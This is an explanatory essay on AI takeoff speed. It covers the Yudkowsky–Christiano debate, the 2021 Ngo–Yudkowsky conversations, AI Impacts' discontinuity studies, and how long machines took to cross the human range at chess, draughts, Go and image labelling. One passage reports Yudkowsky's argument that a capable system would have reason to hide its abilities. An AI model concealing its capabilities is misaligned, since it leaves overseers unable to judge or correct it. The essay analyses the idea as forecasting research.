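# Does the pace of AI progress below human level predict the pace above it?

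## What exactly is being asked?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly extrapolate. They record how well the best systems did on a task each year, fit a curve to the results and extend it. For many tasks, most of the results come from years when machines were worse than people, while the forecast covers the years after machines catch up. AI researchers and writers have argued since at least 2008 about whether the same curve holds in those later years. The best-known participants are Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expects AI to go abruptly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects progress to keep accelerating without a sudden jump. Both work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

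"Does the pace of AI progress below human level predict the pace above it?" can be read as three different questions, and good evidence on one may be of very little use in answering another.

### Three questions in one wording

The single-scale question is whether the yearly gain on one task, measured on one scale, changes around the time programs pass the best humans. In chess, for example, programs improved for decades while masters still beat them, and eventually they beat everybody. Anyone with a long enough list of results can answer the question for a given task. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a conversation from 2021, Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, appealed to records of this kind. He described software progress as quite continuous where it has a clear measure, such as ratings in games.

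A chess program can only play chess, but the forecasts that worry people are about systems that can do nearly everything. We also need to ask, then, whether progress in narrow systems shows how fast general ones will improve. A general system might improve faster, because one change could raise many skills at once, or more slowly, because one missing skill could make the others useless. The scale for measuring general systems is also much harder to define. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* surveys arguments about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. It reports that some people see AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself, as a sudden leap in the ability to play many games with one system. AI Impacts, the forecasting research group that published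 the survey, had not checked this claim and raised the possibility that nobody had put much effort into that measure before.

The automation question is whether the pace human researchers achieved predicts the pace once AI systems do the research. Humans did most of the work behind the trends that forecasters usually extend. One example is Moore's law, on which the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every year and a half. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeats a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asks whether the next generation of chips would still take that long if the designers were minds running a million times faster than ours. Such minds would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Dividing the doubling time by a million gives about 47 seconds, though the actual time would be longer because other inputs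 would become the bottleneck. The year and a half reflects how much thought and money people put into the problem, rather than a law of nature.

Chess shows how much the three can differ. Human engineers improved chess programs both before and after the world champion lost, so even if ratings kept climbing at the old rate, the record doesn't show what happens when AI automates AI research. It bears on generality only for someone who thinks that broad competence comes from adding up narrow skills one at a time. AI research could also speed up enormously once AI does it, without anything unusual happening at the level of the best human chess player.

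### Human level, the human range and pace

"Human level" means performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated task. A program that matches beginners, one that matches professionals and one that matches the world champion have all reached human level in some sense, but decades may separate them. The human range is the span of performance from a beginner to the best living person. How long machines take to cross it depends on its width as well as on how fast they improve.

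Whole occupations are harder to place on a scale than games. To replace a person outright, a machine needs at least adequate ability at every skill the job takes, so by the time its weakest skill is good enough, the others may be far beyond any human's. AI Impacts give the example of self-driving cars, which might notice bicycles much better than human drivers do by the time they are safe enough for all circumstances. But AI Impacts also argue that a machine seldom has to replace a person all at once. People can use it as an aid long before that, if somewhat inefficiently, so its strong skills come into use early.

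Pace is the change per year in a stated measure of performance. The choice of measure matters a lot, as the chess rating system illustrates.

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. Only differences between ratings matter. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again, so a player who leads by d points has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Odds convert into an expected score per game, with a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

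E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−200/400) is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316. Adding 1 gives 1.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in a hundred games.

Now imagine a program that gains exactly 50 Elo points every year, starting 400 points behind a human champion whose own strength stays fixed. (The figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

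| Year | Program's lead over the champion | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 24% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 76% |
| 16 | +400 | 91% |

The program's rating rises at a constant pace, but its expected score rises by 15 percentage points in the first four years, 26 in each of the next two four-year periods, and 15 in the last. Someone who watched only the match results would see progress speed up just as the program drew level with the champion and slow down soon afterwards. Both changes come from the formula, because no score can go above 100%. At the same pace, the program would need 20 years to cross a human range 1,000 rating points wide and five years to cross one 250 points wide.

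Progress can also be measured by its effects on the world, which can change abruptly even when skill grows at a steady rate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year, at a time when nobody can measure it well. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The underlying pace was the same in both years, so Yudkowsky can grant that progress looks smooth on some graph and still expect people to experience it as a shock.

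### Discontinuities

An old trend can fail because the pace changes. It can also fail through a discontinuity, which is a jump that delivers at once what the trend would have taken many years to deliver. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a study of the history of technology, measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend, which is a subjective judgement.

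Expressing a jump as years of progress at previous rates lets one compare chess programs with bridges or explosives. From the Swedish rating list for chess programs, AI Impacts estimated that a jump in computer chess in 2007 was worth a bit over five years, too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

The result of this method depends on which trend one assumes for the earlier data. AI Impacts looked at the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. It contains eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the ships get bigger. People can therefore disagree about whether AI has "jumped" because they disagree about which trend they should have expected beforehand.

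Metrics that start from zero need separate treatment. When a factory makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one. By the formula, that is infinitely many years of progress, though the change is unimportant. AI Impacts set these cases aside. One point of disagreement is whether AGI would be another such case or would start high on some measure that matters.

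Jumps and changes of pace can also occur separately, as in the land speed record. According to AI Impacts, the record contains no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate if it is treated as one linear trend (if it is split into several linear trends, it contains four, of 12 to 25 years). Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. A forecaster in the 1950s could have been right to expect no great leap in any one year and still have been wrong about the later pace by a factor of about ninety.

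### Takeoff, and how the dispute arose

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff is a short one.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each gain helps to produce the next. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea before it had that name, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design still better ones. Yudkowsky opened his long treatment of the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), with that passage.

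In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson online. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave takeoff its usual definition, the passage from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, objects that both endpoints are hard to define. Most later authors have looked for something easier to observe.

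Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff speed by economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest economic growth on record. He thought a slow takeoff more likely than a fast one because somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone builds the thing itself. When Astral Codex Ten summarised the debate, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

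In late 2021, MIRI published barely edited chat logs of this dispute and related ones, most of them from that September and October. Yudkowsky first argued with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, mainly about how hard alignment is and what highly capable AI would be like. He then argued with Christiano about takeoff. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* also lists Shulman, Cotra and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, as participants.

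Others have since proposed different ways to measure the pace. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Cotra prefers to measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials or spacecraft will make in each calendar year once AI does all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its effects on the world grow. These speeds could differ widely if, say, regulators keep capable systems out of use.

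Calling Christiano's view "slow" takeoff misleads people into thinking that powerful AI must be a long way off. He means that weaker AI will already have changed the world a great deal before the strongest systems arrive. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes this complaint and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Smooth progress can also be quick. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where any two neighbouring points are at nearly the same height but the slope is dangerously steep. The essay reports Davidson's own estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

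### Why warning time depends on the answer

If the pace carries over smoothly, people will see the transformation coming. They can test systems somewhat below human level and observe how they fail, and governments will have had a reason to act. Many companies and states will probably hold systems of similar strength, so ordinary politics and competition will shape much of the outcome. In that case, it makes sense to strengthen institutions, and researchers needn't solve every technical problem in advance.

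Most of this would not hold if the change were abrupt. The conventional wisdom could still put transformative AI thirty years away shortly before it appeared. Researchers would have to finish the theory of alignment beforehand, without comparable systems to experiment on, and whoever built the first such system might control what followed. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. She suspects that most people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff at all, only research that speeds up modestly or continues when it would otherwise have stalled.

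Progress also has to be visible to give warning. Yudkowsky has argued that even if capability rises smoothly, the public might see very little of it, because regulators can delay useful products for years and because a sufficiently capable system would have reason to hide what it can do.

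## What did Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2021?

On 14 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky spent more than four hours in a chatroom, with breaks, arguing about how AI would develop from its state at the time into something that could transform or destroy the world. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky had already discussed the difficulty of alignment between 5 and 12 September. In those talks, Yudkowsky had based his case on the claim that a very capable system works out where different courses of action lead and picks one that leads to the outcome it is after, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks any AI able to do really large things will work this way and be dangerous by default.

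Ngo accepted much of this for AI far above human level, but doubted that it was much of a guide to AI at human level or somewhat beyond. Forecasters usually extrapolate from weak systems to strong ones, whereas Ngo was asking whether a theory of very strong systems applies to the weaker ones people will build first.

### The old argument about self-improvement

Ngo began by criticizing Yudkowsky's arguments in the 2008 debate with Hanson, which had put a lot of weight on recursive self-improvement. Ngo said they relied too heavily on a powerful abstraction and neglected how abstractions become "messier" when applied to the real world. He also thought Christiano had made a strong case that AI would advance a great deal before self-improvement took over.

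Yudkowsky conceded the main fact, that AI had become much more capable without improving itself. AlphaZero and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had changed his mind a lot about this, but he didn't remember Christiano changing it. For example, people could now use 10,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, on a problem and get progress. Few people thought about technology in those terms in 2008.

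Yudkowsky explained the mistake with what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure. People like to imagine failing at the interesting part of a project, but they usually fail earlier, at one of many boring points. For example, a company plans for a million people using its app, and then can't hire enough programmers to write it. Yudkowsky described his own error as a related one. He had looked for the strongest argument against Hanson's objections to rapid progress, and had found it in self-improvement. He missed that those objections could fail sooner, because more ordinary methods would scale up and generalise quickly. When Ngo remarked that this sounded more like an "Earlier Success", Yudkowsky answered that the early failure was Hanson's.

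Ngo thought that the messiness of the real world predictably moves outcomes away from what an abstraction implies. If that had happened with self-improvement, it could happen with consequentialism too. Yudkowsky thought that a good abstraction still applies, with some mess around it. In his view, his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. He said he had always meant self-improvement as the way AI would go much further once it was good enough, not as the way it would reach human-level generality. On that reading, large gains below human level don't count against his argument.

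### Do the inferences hold?

Yudkowsky's reply is valid but incomplete. If the claim is that AI will improve itself very quickly once it passes some level L, nothing that happens below L can contradict or confirm it, and nobody knows where L is. A forecast also needs the premise that nothing else important will happen before then, and in 2008 that premise would have been false. Ngo said that leaving it implicit "turns a correct argument about the wrong subject matter into an incorrect argument." Yudkowsky agreed, and said people need to learn to state such premises explicitly.

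I think this concession is larger than it sounded in the chat, at least for forecasting. If ordinary scaling gets AI most of the way to L, then self-improvement begins in a world that already has strong AI, many people who know how to build it, and some experience of how it fails. Earlier that month, Yudkowsky had similarly said it now seemed more plausible to him that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before self-improvement took off.

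Ngo's inference has a different weakness. It rests on one failed forecast, and a forecaster can't work out from "reality is messy" whether progress will be faster or slower than the theory implies. In this case the neglected factor made progress faster, but someone who made a general allowance for mess in 2008 might well have predicted slower progress and ended up further from the truth. Yudkowsky himself objected that the truism is of little use unless you can predict from it which way other things will shift. But Ngo claimed only that the abstraction becomes less useful, and he has a point, because self-improvement explains very little of the progress between 2008 and 2021.

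Ngo also put the argument more carefully. If somebody had told us in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, he argued, we should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AI risk. Likewise, if another revolution may come before AGI, we should be less confident about consequentialism, even if we can't say what the revolution will be. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise was quite possible, but he objected to counting on one that happens to help, which he compared to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. When pressed for a number, he put the chance that a favourable surprise would save humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of one.

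### What would count as evidence?

Ngo then asked what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted in advance. He said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that successful predictions are about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky answered that his theory makes correct predictions all the time, but they look too obvious to impress anyone. For example, it predicts that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. He added that general intelligence has only two major data points, natural selection and human beings, and both are already known. In his view, one can either reason from them openly or rely on some other theory without admitting it.

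The everyday predictions don't help much with extrapolation because they concern people, and Ngo already agreed that people plan. He wanted to know how soon, and how completely, AI systems would come to work like the ideal planner in the theory. In later public comments, reproduced in the published transcript of a discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo explained that he wanted advance predictions to tell a crisp abstraction from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He wrote that one should ask how we know the planets behave as Newton's particular equations say, rather than ask Newton to prove that calculus is powerful.

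Yudkowsky also held people who extend trends to a strict standard. In a follow-on conversation, after Ngo had written up his views, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be much impressed by a graph drawn afterwards to show that progress had been continuous. Somebody would have to have used that graph at the time to predict roughly the right capabilities. They disagreed about the history of neural networks. Ngo thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over many decades, while Yudkowsky remembered a long period when big ones just didn't work, until researchers found a way to train deeper ones in about 2006.

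This is a reasonable standard, but Yudkowsky's own view doesn't meet it either. Ngo asked him whether he had made advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that he couldn't think of any, and that his model isn't supposed to produce them except on rare occasions. He credited Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do. He considered Amodei's view close to Christiano's and counted the prediction as some evidence for it. But it wasn't enough to convince him that scaling up the same design would produce human-equivalent performance.

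### The half-capable period

In September, Ngo had tried to clarify the disagreement by asking what AI would achieve before it became catastrophic. Yudkowsky found this very hard to answer, and used Go to explain why. He could in principle have known enough in 2014 to predict that AI would master Go within two years, but he hadn't predicted it and didn't recall anyone else who had. He argued that if it is that hard to judge how much thinking a board game with fixed rules requires, it will be even harder for engineering or science.

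Soares then restated the disagreement. He suggested that Yudkowsky might be unsure about the economic effects of AI but seemed sure that there would be no lasting "half-capable" period. This would be a period between shallow systems, which mostly memorise patterns, and dangerous ones, which pursue an outcome single-mindedly. Much of Ngo's hope depended on that period. Early in it, researchers could learn how to align real systems. Later, people might be able to use systems that weren't yet dangerous to protect the world from the ones that would be.

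Yudkowsky thought such a period much less likely than Ngo did, but he didn't rule it out. He said he wouldn't get to "yell at reality" if it happened.

As with the human range, the length of this period depends on how wide a range of abilities it covers and how fast AI crosses it. A list of tasks that AI can do safely would show that the range is wide, but not how long people will have to study the systems that do them.

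Yudkowsky's example of a task on the far side was getting an AI to build a nanosystem or biosystem that can make two strawberries identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, and put them on a plate. He expected the first AI able to do this to be one that ends the world. He thought there might be a safer way, but that people would find it too late.

Yudkowsky said the task was difficult because it requires inventing a whole engineering discipline in a domain where fully detailed simulations take too much compute to run in large numbers. AlphaZero could learn from enormous numbers of games against itself because simulating a game of Go accurately takes almost no compute. Nobody can simulate the cells of a strawberry that accurately with so little compute. Ngo thought the bar was reasonable.

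This threshold is at least clear enough that people could agree on whether someone had met it. It is also far above GPT-3's abilities. Most office work, programming and mathematics falls between the two, so the claim that AI won't spend much time in that range is a strong one. Because the task involves physical construction, a system might be able to do the necessary thinking for some time before anyone gave it the equipment to demonstrate this.

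### Why Yudkowsky expected no bump in GDP

Yudkowsky said he expected GDP to stay on its earlier trend until the world ends. One reason was that his model mostly ruled out AI reaching a useful level and staying there for ten years while companies perfected it, regulators approved it and enough people adopted it to affect GDP.

His other reason was that regulation, rather than a lack of technology, holds the economy back. We already know how to manufacture houses cheaply, he said, but the building industry lobbied successfully for rules that prevent it. We can already design a vaccine in a day, but the approval process takes much longer. AI would therefore affect GDP mainly where it helped people get around such rules. He could imagine GDP falling by 5% because language models had learned to file lawsuits and environmental objections automatically.

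Ngo agreed that regulation is a huge problem but didn't think it was nearly severe enough to cause a fast takeoff, though he said he had no strong argument for this yet. A week later Shah commented that Yudkowsky's point was fair and that he now expected somewhat less AI in use before dangerous systems arrive. In November Yudkowsky added that he had understated his confidence. He said he would be very pleasantly surprised if there were five years in which AI systems could dramatically raise world GDP and people really used them for that.

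If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, we can't learn much from GDP about whether capabilities are rising smoothly. Output could stay on trend through years of steady technical progress, or right up to a sudden jump. Ngo saw this problem during the conversation and asked about impressive acts instead of GDP, to separate what AI can do from what people allow it to do or bother to use it for. Towards the end he asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, and by the end of the day Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about the essay with each other.

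### Ngo's case for gradual progress

Eleven days later, Ngo set out his own view in a shared document, and Yudkowsky and others replied in the margins. Ngo began with the "grand challenges" of AI. People had once regarded chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it is essentially useless for real-world tasks. Go required more flexible learning, but the programs that learned it couldn't do anything else. He said the same of the video games StarCraft and Dota and of predicting how proteins fold. He thought AI might soon pass many versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, while remaining far from AGI.

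Ngo expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. He thought Yudkowsky expected otherwise.

Yudkowsky's replies narrowed the disagreement considerably. He accepted that AI might pass restricted Turing tests before the world ended, but thought it would pass an unrestricted one only afterward, because a system posing convincingly as a different kind of mind needs all of that mind's abilities on top of its own. He was also "pretty fine" with an AI first proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He was much less comfortable with an AI designing nanomachinery that factories built from proteins could produce, which he considered a different order of problem and, unlike the proof, one that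 could decide the world's future.

This matters for keeping score. If AI becomes superhuman at mathematics, Ngo's prediction comes true, but Yudkowsky's doesn't fail.

Extrapolating from the grand challenges is also problematic. In the follow-on conversation, Yudkowsky pointed out that the tasks AI masters surprisingly early are the ones that turn out to need surprisingly shallow thought. Many people had expected Go to require much deeper thought than chess. Driving had looked like a good fit for machine learning, but the last 0.1% of driving conditions proved hard for shallow techniques to handle. A list of challenges that narrow systems have already met will contain the tasks that narrow systems can do, so it would look much the same whether or not the remaining tasks need something deeper.

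The list is still some evidence, because people had picked several of these challenges as tests of intelligence before any machine met them. They repeatedly overestimated how general a system would have to be. They may be overestimating it for scientific research as well, though the list doesn't show by how much.

### Is there a continuum from memorising to understanding?

In his other argument, Ngo responded to Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. He thought there was a continuous spectrum between memorisation and general intelligence. To memorise more and more patterns, he argued, a system has to start representing them more abstractly and inferring some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of it. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so he couldn't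 claim to have predicted their success.

Yudkowsky replied that one could believe all this and still doubt that systems built like GPT would keep getting deeper until they matched people. Earlier designs had run into trouble with deeper patterns before the transformer, the type of neural network GPT uses, replaced them. The transformer could run into the same trouble and be replaced too. Progress may therefore stall and restart even if abilities lie on a continuum.

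Ngo expected Yudkowsky to cite human evolution as evidence for a sharp transition, and he offered in advance a different explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Shah described the disagreement in similar terms that November. He expected the heuristics inside AI systems to gradually become less shallow until they amounted to real planning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper qualitative change.

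A comment by Shulman in the margin shows how the two pictures can overlap. He suggested that lowering the error rate of each step in a long chain of reasoning could have much more than proportional effects in programming, engineering and management. In the simplest version, a task takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, so the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

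| Error rate per step | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The error rate falls by the same factor from each row to the next. Someone who tracks it sees regular improvement, while someone who looks only at thousand-step tasks sees almost no success, then occasional success, then a system that usually works. The figures are only an illustration, because real systems can notice and correct mistakes. But a half-capable period might arise in this way, when the system is reliable at hundred-step tasks and almost always fails at thousand-step ones. How long this period lasts depends on how quickly the error rate falls.

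### Hidden thresholds and the village idiot

In the follow-on conversation, Yudkowsky argued more generally that we should expect jumps because complicated systems often have thresholds. He said human history had one, involving language or culture, and that people imagine the story of AI will be smoother only because they don't know it yet. He advised guessing that AI will have some weird thresholds too.

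Ngo answered that humans will be there to do whatever AI can't. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, which he thought was why culture arrived so suddenly. Yudkowsky said something like this was already part of his reason for expecting little effect on GDP. He expected companies to build mostly human businesses with one thing added by AI, take the profits and stop there. Ngo's point is a good reason to expect gradual effects while AI still has gaps. It is a weaker guide to what happens when the last important gap closes and people are no longer needed to fill it.

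Ngo also used one of Yudkowsky's own ideas to argue against him. Yudkowsky had long held that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is small on any scale that includes other animals. Ngo reasoned that AI would become better at scientific research than the village idiot before it reached AGI. If the distance to Einstein is so small, it would be a strange coincidence for narrow AI to stop improving between the two, so narrow AI should surpass Einstein as well.

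Yudkowsky conceded that the range of human ability was a little wider than he used to think, since DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to go from professional level to beating the world's best players. But he suspected that systems without much general intelligence would get stuck below the level of the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test of their disagreement. Ngo proposed giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook in a month, and that remixing sentences about economics has about as much to do with scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic does. Even a future model that could hold its own against an economics professor wouldn't impress him if it had read the arguments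 online. Ngo didn't find this position unreasonable, but he noted that it left few tests on which they would predict different results.

Discussing what it would take to invent nanotechnology made Ngo somewhat more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp discontinuity. It also made him expect AGI later, which would leave more time to do interesting things with narrow AI.

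### How the claims have fared

MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last of these transcripts about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the two men's comments about later systems were on record beforehand.

Ngo stated his expectations more precisely in a March 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He predicted a noticeable and significant ramp-up, though he couldn't say whether it would last more than a couple of years. He expected systems to beat people at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or perhaps a day before they could do strategically vital work that takes six months or a year. He guessed that each tenfold increase in task length would be about as hard as the one before. His main doubt about Yudkowsky's view was still whether claims about the limit of intelligence hold for systems only slightly,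 or even significantly, better than people.

So far, AI progress has followed the order Ngo described. Models could do tasks that take minutes before tasks that take hours, and they can't yet do projects that take many months. But the step he considered strategically vital hasn't been tested.

A few of Yudkowsky's looser remarks are easy to check. In September he said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, and in November he softened this to saying it wouldn't surprise him in the least. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several cities. He also said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, and companies now sell those too. World output hasn't begun anything like the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but neither side's view required that by now.

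In the follow-on conversation, Ngo predicted that "math is like go" and that AI could therefore do it shallowly, given some new techniques. Yudkowsky had much the same sense, at least compared with science. In 2025, language models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have since proved new theorems, though the Riemann hypothesis remains open. This result fits Ngo's continuum better than his grand challenges, because the models that prove theorems also write software and answer questions about medicine and law.

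Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 wouldn't start producing reasonable and correct science papers, and it didn't. He also mostly doubted that GPT-5 would, assuming it used GPT-3's architecture with more layers and more training. His forecast is harder to score for later models, because their developers changed the training methods as well as the scale, and because a correct paper in mathematics isn't the kind of science he had in mind. He had also said that if people did get such papers out of AI within five years, he would suspect that the system had learned something deep. That may be true, but it means a good paper would be evidence against his forecast and not against his theory.

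Yudkowsky's guess about the village idiot is easier to challenge. Current models reason about scientific questions better than most people do. If they are still shallow, then shallow systems have gone well past the point where he expected them to get stuck. If they have some depth, then AI with some depth has been in wide use without ending the world, which looks much like the half-capable period he doubted. He could still reply that this period will be short and end abruptly. No AI has made the two strawberries, so nobody knows yet how quickly AI will move through the rest of the range, or whether self-improvement will take over along the way.

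## What happened when machines passed people at chess, Go and image recognition?

In a handful of tasks, machines have already gone from beginner level to better than any living person. We can check how long that took and whether the pace changed near the top of the human range. The results are also evidence about Yudkowsky's claim that the range from the village idiot to Einstein is narrow, because machines should have crossed a narrow range quickly.

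### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky explains the claim in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He draws a line of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left and a lot of empty space to their right. People usually picture a shorter line, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain design is much further from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Bostrom later used the same picture in *Superintelligence*.

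A forecast about AI also needs the premise that if two brains are alike, getting from a machine as able as one to a machine as able as the other takes little extra engineering. AI Impacts dispute this in *The range of human intelligence*. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to design a better brain. Breaking a random piece of a machine can often make it worse, but that doesn't mean you can improve the machine by adding a random piece. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives an extreme example. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, but AI passed the dead person's level of ability years ago without being about to pass the living person's.

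This removes a reason to expect a quick crossing but doesn't give a reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts' argument for a slow crossing is that people's performance varies widely. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. These gaps are large, but scientific papers and exam points have no known relation to the effort of building a machine. AI Impacts also say they can't tell how much of the variation comes from learning rather than underlying ability.

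*how wide is human level intelligence* treats differences between people as differences in their effective number of neurons, and estimates that a once-in-history genius has about six times as many as the median person. A transformer with six times as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) needs roughly 36 times as much computation to train well. If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, that increase would take about two and a half years. The estimate assumes that brains scale the way transformers do, which its author thinks is probably wrong. But it shows how the human range could look enormous to us and still take developers only a few years to cross.

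Small differences in ability can also have large effects. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that Einstein understood far more than an ordinary physics professor without his brain needing three times as much training. On this view, AI might suddenly accomplish much more once it reaches his level. One commenter replied that Einstein found so much undiscovered physics because he was somewhat more insightful than anyone else and got there first. If so, his record shows the value of being ahead of everyone else, but gives almost no evidence of how steeply ability itself rises.

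### How long the crossings took

AI Impacts collected dates for several tasks, mostly in 2020. The table adds a figure for poker from a separate project.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
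| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Recent learner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Limit Texas hold 'em (poker) | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Most of these dates are less certain than they look in a table. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec to date when machines entered the human range at chess. The diagram puts a machine at about 800 Elo points, a beginner's level, in 1957, and Moravec doesn't appear to give a source for it. Another unsourced diagram puts a machine above 1,000 points in around 1950, several years before anyone wrote a complete chess program for a computer.

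Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his draughts program on television in 1956, and IBM's shares reportedly rose fifteen points when the company showed it to shareholders. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes this as weak evidence that the program played at least as well as a beginner. At the top of the human range, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 and won the title without ever beating him, because he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Most of the paper's data came from Wikipedia, whose accounts of these events contradicted one another in several places.

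In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) used guesses from a programmer who wrote a successful Go program and from a hobbyists' wiki for early programs, which had no ratings because they didn't play in human tournaments. The evidence for her end date is better. In May 2017 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Three games can't establish which was stronger, but in October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 363 points. So even if the May version had been 363 points weaker than Ke Jie, and would have won only 11% of games against him, the October version would have been his equal.

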